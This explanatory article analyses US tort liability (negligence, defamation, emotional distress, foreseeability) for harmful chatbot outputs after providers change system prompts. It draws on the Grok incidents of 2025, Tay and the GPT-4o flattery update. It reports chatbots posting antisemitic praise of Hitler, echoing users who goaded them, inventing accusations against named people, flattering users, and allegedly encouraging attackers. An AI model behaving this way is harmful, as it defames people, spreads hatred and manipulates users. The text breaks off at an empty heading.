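# Legal liability for harmful chatbot outputs after a developer changes the instructions

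## What is a configuration change, and what happened when Grok's instructions changed?

A configuration change is an edit that changes how a chatbot behaves without retraining the underlying model, and it can take effect within minutes. The provider (the company that runs the chatbot for the public and controls its instructions, whether or not it also trained the model) can rewrite the instructions, adjust a filter, connect a tool or alter the surrounding code. Some configuration changes have put hateful or false posts in front of a large audience, and lawyers now have to work out when the provider owes compensation to the people such posts harm.

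In the United States, liability for harmful chatbot outputs has to be decided mostly under laws older than chatbots. Negligence covers harm caused by carelessness, defamation covers false statements that damage a reputation, and product liability covers defective goods. Section 230, a 1996 statute, stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that someone else supplied. Lawyers dispute whether it helps a company whose own model generated the words. European and British law apply different rules to the same harms. Some of the best-documented incidents involve Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X. Elon Musk founded xAI, which has since changed its name to SpaceXAI and then to SpaceXSI.

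### The parts of a deployed chatbot

A chatbot is built around a trained model, which is a very large set of numbers that a developer sets by training on enormous amounts of text. The model takes some text and calculates which words are likely to follow. Its numbers do not change while the public uses the chatbot.

The system prompt is text, separate from the model itself, that the provider places before every conversation to tell the model how to behave. *Prompt Governance?* (Neumann, Sargeant and Singh, 2026) gives the example of a system prompt that rules out content about real public figures and a user who asks for a homework essay on Taylor Swift. The model should refuse, because developers train models to rank the system prompt above the user's request.

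Suppose an X user tags Grok under a post and asks whether the post is accurate. The code around the model collects the thread, may search the web or X, and combines this material with the system prompt and the user's question into one long text. The model continues that text word by word. A filter may check the draft before the code publishes it under Grok's name. The system prompt is included every time, so a sentence added to it at noon affects every reply after noon, to every user and on every subject.

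Retrieved material can also cause harm. The software developer Willison (2025) recorded that in July 2025 xAI found Grok 4 had no answer to the question "What is your surname?", so it searched the internet and picked up a viral joke that its name was "MechaHitler". xAI dealt with the problem by editing the prompt, without changing the model.

Several companies may write instructions that shape a single chatbot reply. *Position is Power* (2025) separates the guidelines that a model's developer builds in from those that a business adds when using the model for a particular purpose. Neither company necessarily sees everything the other has written, which will complicate any argument about whose instructions caused the harm.

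System prompts also tend to be long and mostly procedural. *Configuration, Not Conscience* (Patsakis, Argyropoulos and Alepis, 2026) examines 407 prompts from 62 companies, though most of the prompts were leaked and impossible to verify. Those for chat assistants averaged 5,630 words. By a rough automatic count, about 58 per cent of the words across the collection dealt with tools and procedures and about 5 per cent with safety. The paper compares the prompts to configuration files, but also notes that one sentence can have a decisive effect. A harmful instruction may therefore be a dozen words among several thousand about search tools and formatting, and a hurried reviewer could easily miss it.

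Neumann and colleagues reviewed 287 research papers and found contradictory evidence on how predictably such a line changes a model's behaviour. Some studies report that an edited prompt changes behaviour promptly and in the intended direction. Others report that models lose track of instructions in long conversations, react to the order in which instructions appear, or follow a low-ranking instruction more faithfully than a high-ranking one. The underlying reason is that a system prompt is more text for the model to continue from, not a rule that a computer executes, so it makes some replies more likely and others less likely. In a lawsuit, a provider can argue that nobody could have predicted the particular output, and a plaintiff can answer that a company has more reason to check its edits if it knows their effects are hard to predict.

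Changing the model itself takes more work than editing its prompt. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* contrasts prompt edits with a 2024 experiment in which Anthropic, another AI company, made its chatbot Claude obsessed with the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic's researchers had to find the parts of the model that represented the bridge and then amplify them. OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, which the company withdrew because it made ChatGPT flatter users, also changed the model, so it was not a configuration change in the sense used here.

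### February and May 2025

In February 2025, the week after xAI released Grok 3, X users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation and found in its displayed reasoning an instruction to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed the change. He said an employee who had come from OpenAI added the line, believing it would help, "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation" (Nolan, 2025, *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*). xAI removed the line once users complained, and Babuschkin said Musk had no part in it.

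The line shielded two public figures from criticism and attacked nobody, so it is hard to identify anyone who could sue over it. The episode does show that one employee could change Grok's answers on a current political question, and that outsiders noticed the change before the company did.

The next incident, on 14 May, was much more visible. Grok began inserting remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa into replies on unrelated subjects. People had asked about HBO's name changes, a baseball player's salary and a wrestling match, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*, and CNBC reproduced the behaviour. There is no evidence that South Africa has sponsored or organised killings of white farmers (Czopek, 2025, *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?*). The remarks stopped within hours. That month Grok also posted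 doubts about the number of Jews the Nazis murdered, which xAI attributed to the same edit.

xAI's explanation came late the next day. Somebody had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt at about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and in doing so had got round the company's existing review process. xAI did not name the person or publish the text. The only wording in circulation came from Grok, which told users that its prompt required it to "accept the narrative of 'white genocide' in South Africa as real", even where the query had nothing to do with it. *Grok's Fixation on South Africa* prints that wording with a warning that chatbots often invent such things. It fits what users saw, but it is poor evidence of what the employee typed.

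The company also made three promises, which VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reports in full. xAI would publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a public code-sharing site, so anyone could inspect and comment on each change. It would add checks so employees could not edit the prompt without review. It would also set up a team to monitor Grok's replies around the clock and respond to anything its automated systems missed.

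### July 2025: two accounts of the cause

On 4 July Musk announced that xAI had "improved @Grok significantly". Within three days the published system prompt contained new instructions for Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased" and to "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect", provided those claims were well substantiated.

On Tuesday 8 July Grok praised Hitler, repeated antisemitic stereotypes about Jewish surnames and called itself "MechaHitler". Some of these posts were replies to users who were goading it, and others were unprompted. Michigan Public's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* describes a widely read thread in which Grok claimed to identify a woman in a screenshot, tagged an X account as hers and accused her of celebrating the deaths of children in the recent Texas floods. Reporters found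 that the screenshot appeared to come from a TikTok video posted in 2021, four years before the floods, and the account appeared to have no connection with the woman. Grok stopped giving text replies that afternoon.

Press reports traced the outburst to the published instruction about political incorrectness. Reports differ on when xAI added the line. Michigan Public gives Sunday 6 July, while a programmer quoted by Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt*, gives Monday 7 July. The timing is suggestive on either date, because the line was public before the worst posts appeared and xAI deleted it on the day of the posts.

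Musk's explanation on 9 July had a different emphasis. He wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too eager to please, which placed much of the responsibility on the people who had manipulated it.

xAI's full account followed late on Friday 11 July, with an apology. According to the statement, reproduced in Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025), the cause was an update to an "upstream code path", meaning code that runs before the model receives its text. The update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and stayed live for 16 hours, until roughly three the next afternoon. It revived a set of deprecated instructions, old text that the company no longer meant to use. xAI's engineers ran what they called ablations, taking lines out and comparing the results, and blamed three of them. The first described Grok as "not afraid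 to offend people who are politically correct". The second told it to understand the tone, context and language of a post and reflect them in its reply. The third told it to reply "just like a human" and keep the exchange engaging. Together, the company said, these led Grok to echo whatever was already in a thread, hate speech included. The fault was "independent of the underlying language model", in words that Wccftech's *Grok meltdown xAI apologizes after 16 hour rampage echoing extremist posts* quotes.

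The timing gives some support to xAI's version of events, and an instruction to mirror the tone of a thread would explain why Grok agreed so readily with neo-Nazi accounts. This version also fits Musk's remark, except that it attributes Grok's eagerness to please to xAI's own text. But the evidence for it comes from xAI. Willison noticed in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the sentence about offending the politically correct does not appear in the history of xAI's published prompts. xAI was updating that public record by hand, so an instruction could be in use without appearing there.

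Some outside evidence supports the press account. The New York Times put 41 political survey questions to Grok under the different system prompts that xAI had used over time, as The Decoder reports in *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers*. Asked whether the American left or right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the May prompt and named the left under the 6 July prompt. By 11 July its answers had moved to the right on more than half the questions, though they still leaned left on abortion and discrimination. A version that xAI sold to businesses without these instructions gave much more neutral answers. Prompt edits therefore did move Grok's politics, within limits. However, the questions came from an opinion survey, so the results cannot establish that the published line alone would have produced praise for Hitler.

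The two explanations are compatible. If xAI removed the published line only on 8 July, Grok was probably working for some hours under both sets of instructions, each of which treated giving offence as unimportant. Both probably contributed, though nobody outside the company can measure how much each did.

The promises xAI made in May look weak given this timeline. Publishing the prompts let reporters read the "politically incorrect" line before the scandal broke, but it did not reveal the instructions that xAI blamed. A rule that employees must submit prompt edits for review may not catch a code update that restores old prompt text. On monitoring, xAI said it noticed the bad replies on the morning of 8 July, but the faulty code ran until the afternoon.

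xAI's response may matter as much to a court as the original edit. According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"*, the revised prompt still told Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, but added the condition that empirical evidence support them. A provider that keeps or restores such wording after an episode like this will find it harder to claim it had no warning.

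### Deliberate, accidental and unauthorised changes

A deliberate change is one the provider intended to make, such as the published instruction of July. The provider need not have intended the consequences, and nothing in the record suggests that xAI wanted its chatbot to praise Hitler. An accidental change is one the provider made by mistake, which is how xAI described the code update. An unauthorised change is one that an employee made against company rules, as xAI said of the edit in May. The February edit is harder to classify, because Babuschkin complained that the employee had not asked anyone but did not say that any rule required it. A company that lets staff edit a live prompt on their own initiative may have authorised such edits without realising it.

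Courts would examine different conduct depending on whether the change was deliberate, accidental or made by an employee who broke the rules. If it was deliberate, people at the company read the new sentence and approved it, so a court can ask what a reasonable person would have expected it to do. Their emails and test results may also show what they actually expected. If the change was accidental, there was no such decision, so the argument is about why obsolete instructions were still in the code and why nobody caught them before the update went live. If an employee broke the rules, the provider will say that the act was not its own. But employers are liable for many wrongs that employees commit in the course of their work, and the provider may separately be at fault for leaving the prompt so easy to change.

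For now, these labels are based largely on what the provider says. xAI never identified the person who made the May edit, and a company facing criticism has an obvious reason to call a change "unauthorised" or "accidental" rather than "deliberate". A lawsuit could test that description, because each side can demand the other's documents and question witnesses under oath. The sexualised images that Grok later made complicate matters further, because users requested them and so played a larger part in the harm.

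### The legal terms

Most of these claims are torts, civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for money. The most common is negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take the care a reasonable person would have taken. The plaintiff must show that each of four elements is more likely than not: the defendant had a legal duty to take care towards someone in the plaintiff's position, the defendant breached that duty, the plaintiff suffered damage of a kind the law compensates, and the breach caused that damage.

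Causation requires that the harm would not have happened without the breach and that it was foreseeable, meaning that a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have expected harm of this general kind. Configuration changes make the first requirement unusually testable, because engineers can put the same questions to the same model with and without the disputed line. xAI did this after the July posts, and the New York Times did something similar from outside the company. The method is limited because a model can answer the same question differently from one attempt to the next, and a provider may have retired the relevant version by the time anyone sues.

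Under strict liability, the plaintiff does not have to show carelessness. Here the doctrine applies mainly to defective products, and the plaintiff must still prove the defect, the injury and that the defect caused the injury. If a court accepted that a chatbot was a product and that its instructions made it defective, it would matter much less whether the provider had changed the instructions on purpose or by mistake.

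A defamation plaintiff must show that a false statement of fact about an identifiable person was communicated to someone else and damaged that person's reputation. American law also requires fault. A private individual usually has to prove at least negligence, while a public official or public figure has to prove actual malice, which means that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was, and does not require spite. Grok's post about the woman in the screenshot is closer to defamation than its praise of Hitler, because it accused a particular person of something she could prove she had not done. Actual malice is difficult to apply when software composed the sentence and no employee read it before it appeared, because it is hard to identify the person whose knowledge counts.

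How much an American ruling proves depends on the stage of the case. A motion to dismiss is an early request to end the case, and in deciding it the judge assumes that the plaintiff's factual allegations are true. If the complaint alleges that engineers warned of hateful output and managers released the change anyway, the judge accepts that and asks only whether the law would then provide a remedy, so a plaintiff who survives the motion hasn't yet proved anything. Summary judgment comes later, after both sides have gathered evidence, and the judge grants it when no material fact is in real dispute and the law favours one side. By then, a provider that blames a rogue employee or a stray code update should have had to produce the access logs, the review records and the old instructions.

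## Which hateful or defamatory outputs can anyone sue over?

Even a plaintiff who can prove every detail of a configuration change must still show a harm that American law compensates. How offensive an output is doesn't reliably indicate whether it caused such a harm. Grok's praise of Hitler in July 2025, for example, caused much of the outrage but probably gave nobody grounds to sue.

A false statement of fact about a named person or company can support a defamation suit. A hateful statement about a large group usually supports no private suit. A threat or a degrading post about a named individual may support a claim for emotional distress, but such claims are hard to win. If a chatbot's words lead somebody to attack a third person, the victim has the kind of injury negligence law is meant to address, but courts have long been reluctant to hold anyone liable for what a reader does in response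 to words. Most of these rules are state law and vary in detail, and the First Amendment's protection of speech limits all of them.

### False statements about a person or company

In 2023 ChatGPT told a law professor researching sexual harassment that another law professor, Jonathan Turley, had harassed students. It cited a Washington Post article that did not exist, as Browning (2026) recounts in *Libel by Chatbot?* The accusation was specific, checkable and about one identifiable man. A company can also sue over a false statement that damages its business.

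Insults and opinions are not defamatory, because nobody can prove them false. The wording of an instruction therefore affects the kind of legal trouble that follows. An edit that makes a chatbot readier to repeat rumours as fact will produce statements that people can sue over, whereas making it ruder will mostly produce abuse.

### Hatred of a group

A defamation plaintiff must show that the statement was "of and concerning" him, meaning that people would reasonably take it to refer to him in particular. According to the Digital Media Law Project's *Who Can Sue For Defamation*, a member of a group can sue over a statement about the group only if the group is so small that readers would take the statement to mean him, or if the circumstances point to him even though the group is large. Courts have often allowed claims for groups of 25 or fewer, but that number is only a rough guide.

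Claims by members of larger groups fail easily. The Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press describes one court that refused to let a businessman sue over a programme about Nigerians who did business with Americans, and another that rejected a claim by Michigan hunters over two documentaries. Similarly, a chatbot that repeats stereotypes about Jewish surnames is talking about millions of people, so no individual can claim that the statement was about him. Even members of a small group may be unable to sue if the group is part of the government. In Dean v. Dearing, the Supreme Court of Virginia upheld the dismissal of Dean's claim over statements about a town's police department, which the trial judge had read as criticism of the department and not of Dean.

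The second exception could matter more for chatbots than it has for newspapers. Grok replies to particular accounts, often in threads about particular people. If a user asks whether a named shopkeeper is honest and the chatbot answers that people of his religion are thieves, readers will take the answer to be about him. He would still have to persuade a court that the answer was a statement of fact and not just abuse.

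Outside defamation, the United States has no general tort of hate speech, and a state that created one would face a First Amendment challenge. In Beauharnais v. Illinois (1952), the Supreme Court upheld an Illinois criminal law against group libel. It has never formally overruled that decision, but the Court's later free speech rulings have removed most of its force. Germany criminalizes incitement to hatred against racial and religious groups as well as Holocaust denial, and Britain criminalizes stirring up racial hatred with threatening, abusive or insulting words. Enforcement falls mainly to prosecutors, so even in those countries a member of the insulted group does not automatically get damages.

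### Emotional distress

If a chatbot degrades or threatens someone without saying anything false about them, that person might sue for intentional infliction of emotional distress. In most states, the plaintiff must prove that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, that the conduct was extreme and outrageous, and that it caused severe distress. Courts apply these requirements very strictly. In Maryland, for instance, the conduct must go beyond all possible bounds of decency, and the distress must be so severe that no reasonable person could be expected to endure it.

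The leading case on the constitutional limit is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011). Members of the Westboro Baptist Church had picketed near the funeral of Matthew Snyder, a Marine killed in Iraq, with signs such as "Thank God for Dead Soldiers". A jury awarded his father $2.9 million in compensation and $8 million in punitive damages, and the trial judge cut the punitive damages to $2.1 million. The Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the First Amendment barred the entire award. The signs dealt mostly with matters of public concern, such as the morals of the nation and scandals in the Catholic clergy. The Court reasoned that a jury allowed to punish such speech for being "outrageous" might punish opinions it dislikes.

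The Supreme Court's reasoning in Snyder v. Phelps would clearly cover a chatbot's tirade about immigration that is addressed to nobody, if courts treat chatbot output as speech. A violent fantasy about a private user might get less protection, because the Court said that speech on purely private matters often does. The difficult cases will be posts in which a chatbot joins a political argument and attacks one of the people in it. A provider would point out that a few of Westboro's signs may also have been aimed at the Snyders, and that the Court looked at the dominant theme of the whole protest. The user could answer that the chatbot's reply named him and targeted nobody else.

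The decision's reach is also uncertain. The Court called its holding narrow. It declined to consider a denunciation of the family on the church's website, partly because "an Internet posting may raise distinct issues", and Justice Breyer wrote separately that states are not always powerless to protect private individuals from verbal attack. The majority also relied on Westboro having held and preached its beliefs for years. That reasoning fits badly where the provider disowns the words as soon as it sees them.

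Public figures who sue for emotional distress must also show a false statement of fact made with actual malice, which brings the claim close to defamation. This requirement dates from 1988, when the Supreme Court threw out an emotional distress judgment that the preacher Jerry Falwell had won over a parody in Hustler magazine, as the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Hustler Magazine v. Falwell (1988)* recounts.

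Even a private plaintiff must show that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, which will be hard because an engineer who edits a system prompt has usually never heard of the person the chatbot later abuses. If the provider's own tests had produced attacks on named users and it released the change anyway, a plaintiff could argue recklessness. Failing to test would normally be only carelessness, which is not enough. Some courts also require that the conduct was directed at the plaintiff. In Garcia v. Character Technologies, a suit over a 14-year-old's suicide after conversations with a chatbot, the judge rejected the mother's own claim because the conduct, even if outrageous, was directed at her son, and she was not present (Rinkerman, 2026, *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*).

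### Why negligence does not fill the gap

Negligence law mainly protects people's bodies and property, so it fits hateful outputs poorly, even though it seems the obvious claim over a careless configuration change. Most states allow recovery for distress alone only in limited situations, such as when the plaintiff narrowly escaped injury, saw a close relative hurt, or had a special relationship with the defendant. Ordinary users who read something vile on a social network are in none of these situations.

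Courts are also wary of claims for purely financial losses, because one mistake can cost an unlimited number of strangers money. The Ninth Circuit's *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) cites a decision that investors could not recover losses from relying on an inaccurate financial publication. A narrower claim, negligent misrepresentation, covers people who rely on information that a business supplied to guide them, but generally only a limited group whom the supplier had in mind. A trader who acted on a chatbot's false public post about a company would probably fall outside that group.

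A person whose only injury is to his reputation normally has to sue for defamation. Otherwise plaintiffs could call the same complaint "negligence" and avoid the rules that protect speakers.

A provider can therefore carelessly expose millions of people to such outputs and owe none of them anything in negligence, because nearly all the harm is offence. This changes when someone is physically hurt.

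### When words lead to physical injury

The older cases concern books, magazines and games. In Winter, two mushroom enthusiasts relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, picked and ate a deadly species, and needed liver transplants. The Ninth Circuit held that the publisher had no duty to check the book's accuracy, and added that the First Amendment would have discouraged the court from creating one. It noted that a publisher could take on such a duty, as *Good Housekeeping* had done by putting its seal of guarantee on a product.

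Lawyers often cite the Fifth Circuit's *Herceg v. Hustler Magazine, Inc.* (1987) for the same proposition, but its holding is narrower. A 14-year-old died after trying a form of sexual asphyxiation that Hustler had described, with at least ten warnings. His mother and the friend who found him won at trial on a theory of incitement, and the Fifth Circuit reversed. They had not appealed the trial judge's earlier dismissal of their negligence claims, so the Fifth Circuit never ruled on those. It did say that "mere negligence" cannot support liability under the incitement doctrine, and it worried that a contrary rule would expose anyone who wrote about the dangers of crack cocaine or hang-gliding to liability.

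The most useful case for a provider is the Sixth Circuit's *James v. Meow Media, Inc.* (2002). After a 14-year-old in Kentucky shot eight fellow students, killing three, the victims' parents sued the makers of violent games, a film and several websites he had used. The court found no duty of care, reasoning that people may generally assume that others will not commit crimes, and that going from shooting characters on a screen to shooting classmates was too unusual to foresee. Liability for ideas would also raise serious First Amendment problems, which the court did not decide. Speech that causes violence normally loses protection only under the test in *Brandenburg v. Ohio*, which asks whether the speaker intended to produce imminent lawless action and was likely to do so.

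Defendants have not always won. California's Supreme Court held a radio station liable in *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975) after teenagers racing to win its prize caused a fatal crash. A federal appeals court allowed a suit against the publisher of a manual for contract killers, but the publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it meant to help criminals (Hauprich, *A Triple Homicide, a Book Publisher, and the First Amendment*). In a more typical case, *Eimann v. Soldier of Fortune Magazine, Inc.* (1989), the Fifth Circuit overturned a $9.4 million negligence verdict over a classified ad through which a man had hired his wife's killer.

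### Do the old cases fit machine-written text?

A provider has real arguments that they do. Its users are readers too, and they lose something if it blocks lawful answers about drugs, weapons or politics for fear of lawsuits. The Sixth Circuit also objected that a negligence jury weighs the burden of a precaution against the damage without considering the value of the speech, and need not say which precaution it had in mind. That objection applies with some force to a system prompt of several thousand words, because the provider might not know after a verdict which sentence it should have left out.

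Still, a chatbot provider differs considerably from the defendants in Winter and James. The publisher in Winter bought finished copies of the book from someone else and "neither wrote nor edited" it. A chatbot provider writes the instructions and its system generates the reply, so it is closer to an author than to that publisher. The game makers in James did not know that the killer existed. The Sixth Circuit stressed that in every case it had found holding a defendant liable for creating a high risk of someone else's crime, the defendant knew that particular person was prone to commit it. A chatbot provider may hold months of conversation with the attacker, and its chatbot wrote each answer for him alone.

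A plaintiff can also base his complaint on the release of an untested change rather than on the words themselves, just as he might complain of an untested brake. This is a reasonable description of the carelessness, but the injury still came through what somebody read, and a judge may well conclude that the suit is about content. Whether a chatbot's output counts as speech is also unsettled. In an early ruling in May 2025, the judge in Garcia was unwilling to say that it does (The Star, *In lawsuit over teen's death, US judge rejects arguments that AI chatbots*, 2025), and the case settled before any higher court could consider the point.

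Winter seems to offer weak protection to a provider whose own system wrote the text. James offers stronger protection, at least where the provider had no warning about the attacker, because its reasoning about crime and foreseeability does not depend on who wrote the words.

Pending suits against OpenAI may test this. Vandana Joshi, whose husband died in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the gunman over several months and helped him plan. OpenAI has asked a Florida federal court to dismiss a suit over the shooting, arguing that it could not have known of the plan and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A victim's widow has replied that the First Amendment does not protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*).

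The suits over a school shooting at Tumbler Ridge, in Canada, more directly involve a changed chatbot. The plaintiffs say that an update to ChatGPT in autumn 2025 made it easier for the killer to get violent material. OpenAI responds that she complained about the new version and that her use then fell by more than 90 per cent, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *OpenAI申请驳回校园枪击案诉讼，称没有义务向警方预警* (2026). OpenAI had banned one of her accounts in June 2025, and staff had discussed calling the police, so it cannot claim, as the game makers could, that it did not know of the killer. It denies that it has a psychotherapist's duty to warn when a patient threatens a particular person. That defence answers a claim that OpenAI stayed silent better than a claim that its update made things worse.

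### One instruction, three posts

Suppose a provider adds an instruction telling its chatbot to match the tone of any thread and never to soften a reply to avoid offence. Within an hour, the chatbot publishes three posts. In one it calls a religious minority vermin, in another it falsely states that a named schoolteacher went to prison for fraud, and in the third it describes in detail how to beat up a named user.

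Probably nobody can sue over the slur. It doesn't support a defamation claim because it is abuse, not a factual statement, and is not about any particular member of the minority. A believer deeply upset by it would have no physical injury to support a negligence claim. A claim for emotional distress would have to meet the high standard for outrageous conduct and overcome the protection for speech on public matters.

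The teacher has the best case. She is identifiable, the statement is false and damaging, and other people read it. If the school dismissed her because of it, she can claim her lost earnings as part of her defamation damages, although negligence law would probably not compensate lost earnings alone. She would still have to prove fault for a sentence that no employee wrote or read, and overcome any Section 230 defence.

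The violent post states no fact about the user, so defamation is of little help. Civil assault requires fear of imminent physical contact, which a post rarely causes. His remaining claim is intentional infliction of emotional distress. Being a private person helps him, but he must prove severe distress and at least recklessness, and the provider will say it had never heard of him. His claim is stronger if complaints about similar posts arrived early in the hour and the provider left the instruction in place.

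If a reader carries out the beating, the user has a physical injury and can also sue in negligence. The provider would rely on James, and would add that Brandenburg requires intent to cause violence, which it never had. But the post named the victim and described the attack, so the link between the words and the injury is much more direct than the link in James between a video game and a school shooting.

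## When is a harmful output foreseeable?

If a chatbot describes how to beat up a named user and a reader then does so, the victim has the kind of injury that negligence law compensates. The victim still loses the lawsuit if no reasonable provider would have expected harm of that general kind. This requirement, called foreseeability, can arise at three points in the same case. A judge may consider it in deciding whether the provider owed the victim any care. A jury considers it in deciding whether the provider was careless. The court must also decide whether the injury came from the risk that made the provider's conduct careless or from some other risk.

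### Duty, carelessness and the scope of the risk

The Restatement (Third) of Torts is a summary of the law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, professors and practising lawyers. State courts may adopt it or ignore it. Under section 7, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm ordinarily has a duty to take reasonable care. A judge can make an exception for a whole class of cases, but must state the policy or principle that justifies it. The Restatement disapproves of judges finding no duty because the harm in a particular case looks unforeseeable. It leaves foreseeability to juries, because a small change in the facts can greatly change how much risk a person should have seen.

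Under section 3, the jury decides whether a defendant was careless by weighing the foreseeable likelihood and severity of harm against the burden of preventing it. Zipursky (2009) explains in *Foreseeability in Breach, Duty, and Proximate Cause* that this likelihood is judged as a reasonable person would have seen it beforehand, rather than in hindsight. This standard applies whether or not the defendant actually saw the risk. The drafters added that a reasonable person sometimes has to find out how likely an injury is. If an engineer testifies that he had no idea what a new instruction would do, his testimony may therefore be evidence that he was careless not to check.

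Section 29 limits liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful. In the drafters' example, a hunter hands a loaded shotgun to a child, who drops it and breaks her toe. His conduct was wrongful because she might shoot somebody, so he is not liable for the broken toe. As Zipursky points out, anyone could foresee a child dropping a gun, so this test is slightly stricter than asking whether the injury was foreseeable.

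The Supreme Court of Iowa applied these rules to an accident caused by a trampoline in *Thompson v. Kaczinski* (2009). A couple took the trampoline apart and left the pieces unsecured in their yard, about 38 feet from a rural road. A few weeks later, a storm blew the top onto the road, and a driver who swerved to avoid it lost control and rolled his car. The lower courts dismissed his suit because they thought the accident was unforeseeable. The Supreme Court adopted the Restatement's approach and sent the case to trial. A jury could find that the couple should have known that strong winds occasionally occur in Iowa in September and could carry the pieces onto the road, and the couple did not have to foresee the particular storm or driver.

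Justice Cady agreed with the result but objected that nobody had shown how the wind could have moved the trampoline. He thought a court might be right to dismiss the case if the trampoline's cover had been lying flat on the ground. This objection will be harder to answer for a plaintiff suing over a chatbot, because jurors know something about wind but almost nothing about system prompts. The plaintiff will need experts to show how the disputed sentence in the prompt changes the chatbot's replies.

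Arizona, like Iowa, keeps foreseeability out of the duty question, but it rejects the Restatement's general duty and makes the plaintiff prove that a duty exists. In Florida, by contrast, a duty arises when an activity poses a general and foreseeable risk to others and the defendant can control that risk. The judge in Garcia applied that rule in May 2025. According to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*, she held that the defendants "created a foreseeable risk of harm" by releasing the chatbot to the public. She relied on allegations, not yet proved, that they knew of the dangers. Rinkerman notes that how far providers must go to identify likely misuse is still an open question.

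The choice of rule could decide a case. In James v. Meow Media, the Sixth Circuit found no duty partly because the school shooting was too unusual to foresee, so the game makers won without a trial. In a state that follows the Restatement, a provider would normally have to make the same argument to a jury. To win before trial, it would need a broader reason for the court to find no duty, most obviously the protection of speech.

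### What counts as the same kind of harm?

Only the general kind of harm has to be foreseeable, so the outcome may depend on how broadly the court describes the harm. If the court describes the harm from Grok's posts of July 2025 as "offensive text", almost any instruction to be blunter makes it foreseeable. But American law doesn't usually compensate people for offensive text, and such a loose description would let a plaintiff recover for nearly anything that followed. "Antisemitic text" is closer to what happened, and it was a likely result of telling a chatbot to match the tone of threads on a network where antisemites post. That description still leaves out the injury, so a Jewish user who was assaulted after such a post would also have to show that violence was foreseeable.

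The description "a false crime attributed to a particular person" identifies a legal wrong, but the plaintiff must also connect the accusation to the edit. Any provider should now expect its chatbot to invent accusations occasionally, whatever the system prompt contains. ChatGPT falsely accused Jonathan Turley of sexual harassment in 2023 although nobody had told it to be rude. If the edit was careless because a blunt chatbot might abuse people, a false report that a teacher went to prison for fraud seems to fall outside that risk, like the broken toe. An instruction to treat media viewpoints as biased, which xAI added in July 2025, has a closer connection to the false report because it may lead the chatbot to discount reporting that would have corrected the error.

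The Restatement sections above concern physical harm. In a defamation suit by a private person, negligence usually means failing to take reasonable care to determine whether the statement was true. A court would still have to decide how precisely the provider should have foreseen the error. It should describe the risk in terms close to the injury, such as false accusations against people the chatbot discusses or violence against people it threatens. A broader description would make almost any harm foreseeable, while a narrower one would require the provider to predict the chatbot's exact words.

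### The wording and earlier incidents

The easiest evidence of foreseeability to obtain is the instruction itself. A developer who describes a chatbot as "not afraid to offend" anyone can foresee that it is likely to cause offence. The instruction to reflect a post's tone is less obviously dangerous, but anyone who knew that some threads on X are hateful could have foreseen hateful replies. By xAI's own account, which Willison (2025) reprints, the chatbot roughly followed that instruction.

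Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism organisation, told Czopek that a single sentence can fundamentally change how these systems respond, and that turning up political incorrectness will produce "a flood of politically incorrect posts". However, he said this after such posts had appeared. Messages that xAI's engineers wrote before the release would be far better evidence of what a reasonable person could have expected.

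The Restatement acknowledges that a provider's own history can make a previously unforeseeable risk foreseeable. By July, xAI had seen one inserted line change Grok's answers about misinformation and another cause it to bring up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball. xAI could no longer plausibly argue that a sentence in the prompt was too minor to affect replies on unrelated subjects.

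*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) documents a week of changes to Grok's published prompt, including a repair xAI made on 12 July by adding the line "You never parrot the crap from context." American evidence rules generally stop a plaintiff from using a repair to prove that the defendant was careless before making it, since companies might otherwise delay repairs. But if a later edit again told Grok to imitate its surroundings and somebody sued over it, the line could help to show what xAI knew by 12 July.

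Other companies' failures count too if they are similar enough to serve as a warning. The best-known example is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in March 2016. Users sent it racist and sexist remarks, which some asked it to repeat, and within a day it was praising Hitler. Microsoft withdrew it and apologised, saying it had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had overlooked this attack.

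Tay is strong evidence that the July 2025 posts were foreseeable. Tay and Grok both replied publicly on the same network and echoed hostile users. xAI could answer that Tay was built to learn from its conversations, whereas Grok's model did not change while people used it. That difference matters for engineering, but the relevant lesson from Tay is that a public chatbot can produce harmful posts when it imitates whoever talks to it. Tay is much weaker evidence about the May edit, which made Grok raise a political subject that users had not mentioned, and it has little bearing on cases where a chatbot invents crimes.

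In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o flatter users. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026) reports that the company took a week to reverse it. Providers then had warning that an update could change a chatbot's manner for everyone at once, but the comparison is more distant because the fault was flattery rather than hatred.

### Experiments that changed only the prompt

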